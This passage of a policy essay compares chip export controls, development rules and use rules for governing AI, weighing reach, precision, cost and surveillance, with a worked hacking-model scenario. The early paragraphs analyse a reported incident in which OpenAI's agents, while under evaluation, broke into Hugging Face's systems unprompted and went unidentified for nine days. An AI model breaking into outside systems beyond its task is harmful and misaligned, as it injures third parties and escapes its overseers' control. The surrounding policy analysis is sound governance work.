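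The EU's rules on use would have helped little. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Ansari cites legal research finding that the Act does cover systems companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but OpenAI was still evaluating its agents. Criminal law forbids break-ins, but American prosecutors normally have to show intent, and nobody seems to have ordered this one. Hugging Face could have sued for negligence. The threat of a lawsuit might make a developer more careful, but a court would act only after the damage.

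Export controls did not apply either, since OpenAI is an American company. The test probably needed few chips by OpenAI's standards. Suppose the model had a trillion weights, each copy ran on 32 H100s, and each copy served 50 agents at once:

1,200 ÷ 50 × 32 = 768 chips

A regulator watching for large training runs would have had no reason to notice the agents. A strict enough cap on training could have prevented OpenAI from building the model at all, but officials would have had to set it at the right level in advance, and it would also have blocked every harmless use of the model. Records of who was using which servers might have helped after the attack began. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use such records to trace a harmful system and have the cloud company shut it down. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents.

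A rule on development could have addressed the breach most directly, by requiring OpenAI to run hacking tests on computers with no route to the internet, monitor messages between agents, and give someone the job of stopping the test. The rules in force were much less specific. California lets large developers write their own safety plans. It defines critical incidents mostly as deaths, injuries and catastrophes, plus cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that points to such a catastrophe. A break-in at another company may not qualify. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks is broader, but in July the Commission could not yet fine anyone for neglecting it.

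Development rules can also add to this danger because they encourage companies to test for dangerous abilities, and in this case the test itself caused the damage. A law that requires such tests also needs to specify how to contain them.

### Power over the chips

Besides leading to lost sales and retaliation, input controls are blunt. An embargo on China affects a hospital in Shanghai as well as the army. Sastry and colleagues add that controls on whole countries can make researchers feel that governments are targeting them for their background.

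Officials who control access to chips also gain power over which companies, universities and countries can build advanced AI. Established companies may lobby them to keep competitors out, and an authoritarian government could use the same power against its opponents. Some proposals try to divide that power. In one, a large training run could start only if several parties approved it with digital signatures. This would prevent any one party from starting a dangerous run alone, but it would also let each of them block useful runs.

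Private companies already hold much of the power over AI's inputs. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links between about 9,700 organisations. They warn that companies controlling scarce inputs such as compute can set prices and terms of access for everyone who depends on those inputs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also build their own models. A law requiring them to check their customers would give them more information about and power over some of their competitors.

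Monitoring chips is also a form of surveillance. A central record of who is training what would reveal commercial secrets and attract spies. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the checking and how they would protect the information. They think monitoring software on chips should report only a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and not the training data.

Controls on AI chips can exempt ordinary users for now. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres.

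Poorer countries have their own complaint. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given every country in its middle tier the same basic quota of chips, even though India has almost forty times as many people as Poland. Richer countries also object. France's AI Commission said that parts of President Biden's executive order "contribute to reinforcing American dominance".

Governments can also widen access to computing power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, which use public money to give researchers computing time. These programs help scientists in rich regions most. A United Nations advisory body has proposed "federated access" to compute for countries that cannot afford their own. This would be hard to combine with strict export controls.

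The legal basis for monitoring is uncertain too. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help it open a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI paid someone else to break in before a court could decide whether a company must cooperate. Bernabei and colleagues expect similar disputes if governments require monitoring software on AI chips. An international system could take even longer to set up. The United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded eleven years later.

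### Problems with the other two approaches

Development rules depend heavily on developers, who run most of the tests, write most of the reports and have an interest in the result. Ansari cites a criticism that the EU's concept of systemic risk leaves private companies to define the risks they are supposed to control. Regulators could respond by requiring approval for each release, but that would give officials power over publication much like their power over chips. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments would keep extending this power, from approving models to restricting open weights and the movement of researchers.

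Rules on use can lead to closer surveillance than chip controls do, because records of chatbot questions include people's illnesses, debts and family quarrels, while records of training runs are mostly about companies. Ansari studied twenty ways to monitor or control models in use and found that large providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen. But these methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not too skilled. He rated none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

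| | Input controls | Development rules | Use rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach over foreign actors | Strong while a few allied countries supply the chips, weak once the weights have spread | Covers developers that operate or sell in the country | Covers users and companies that the courts can reach |
| Precision | Low, because the same chips serve many purposes | Medium, because tests can separate risky models from harmless ones | High for uses that the law lists |
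| Timing | Before training | During training, testing and release | At the point of use, with most penalties after the harm |
| Information needed | Who holds and rents chips | Training compute, test results and safety plans | What people do with a model, and why |
| Cost to harmless users | Less compute or none, sometimes for a whole country | Later releases and more refused requests | Paperwork for listed uses, and loss of privacy if monitoring is broad |
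| Likely way of failing | Smuggling, rentals, better algorithms or copied models | Poor tests, a model below the trigger, or a developer beyond the law's reach | Nobody finds the user, or nobody can undo the harm |

### A model that can hack

Suppose an American company trains a model that can find unknown flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids and write programs to exploit them.

Chip controls place no limits on that company. They may delay a Chinese developer trying to build an equivalent, perhaps by about a year. They offer much less protection if someone steals the weights, and a criminal who can buy access to the model doesn't need chips.

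Development rules can be most effective in the first few months. They can require the company to test the model in isolation, guard the weights, and give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The advantage disappears when a developer elsewhere publishes a model with the same skills. If Moonshot offered such a model in Europe, the EU could demand tests and safeguards, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

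Rules on the use of AI add less for hacking than for hiring or lending, because most countries already treat hacking as a crime. A government could require companies to check the identity of customers who want advanced help with hacking, and to refuse those they can't verify. This would hinder unskilled criminals who rely on commercial services, but also honest security researchers, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. A foreign intelligence service with its own copy of the model could ignore the rule.

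None of the three kinds of rule fixes the flaws in the hospital's software. Toner's buffer is useful only if the hospital repairs them before attackers get a similar model, and many hospitals don't have the staff to do that. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to use AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and small public agencies, as technology companies already do with their own.
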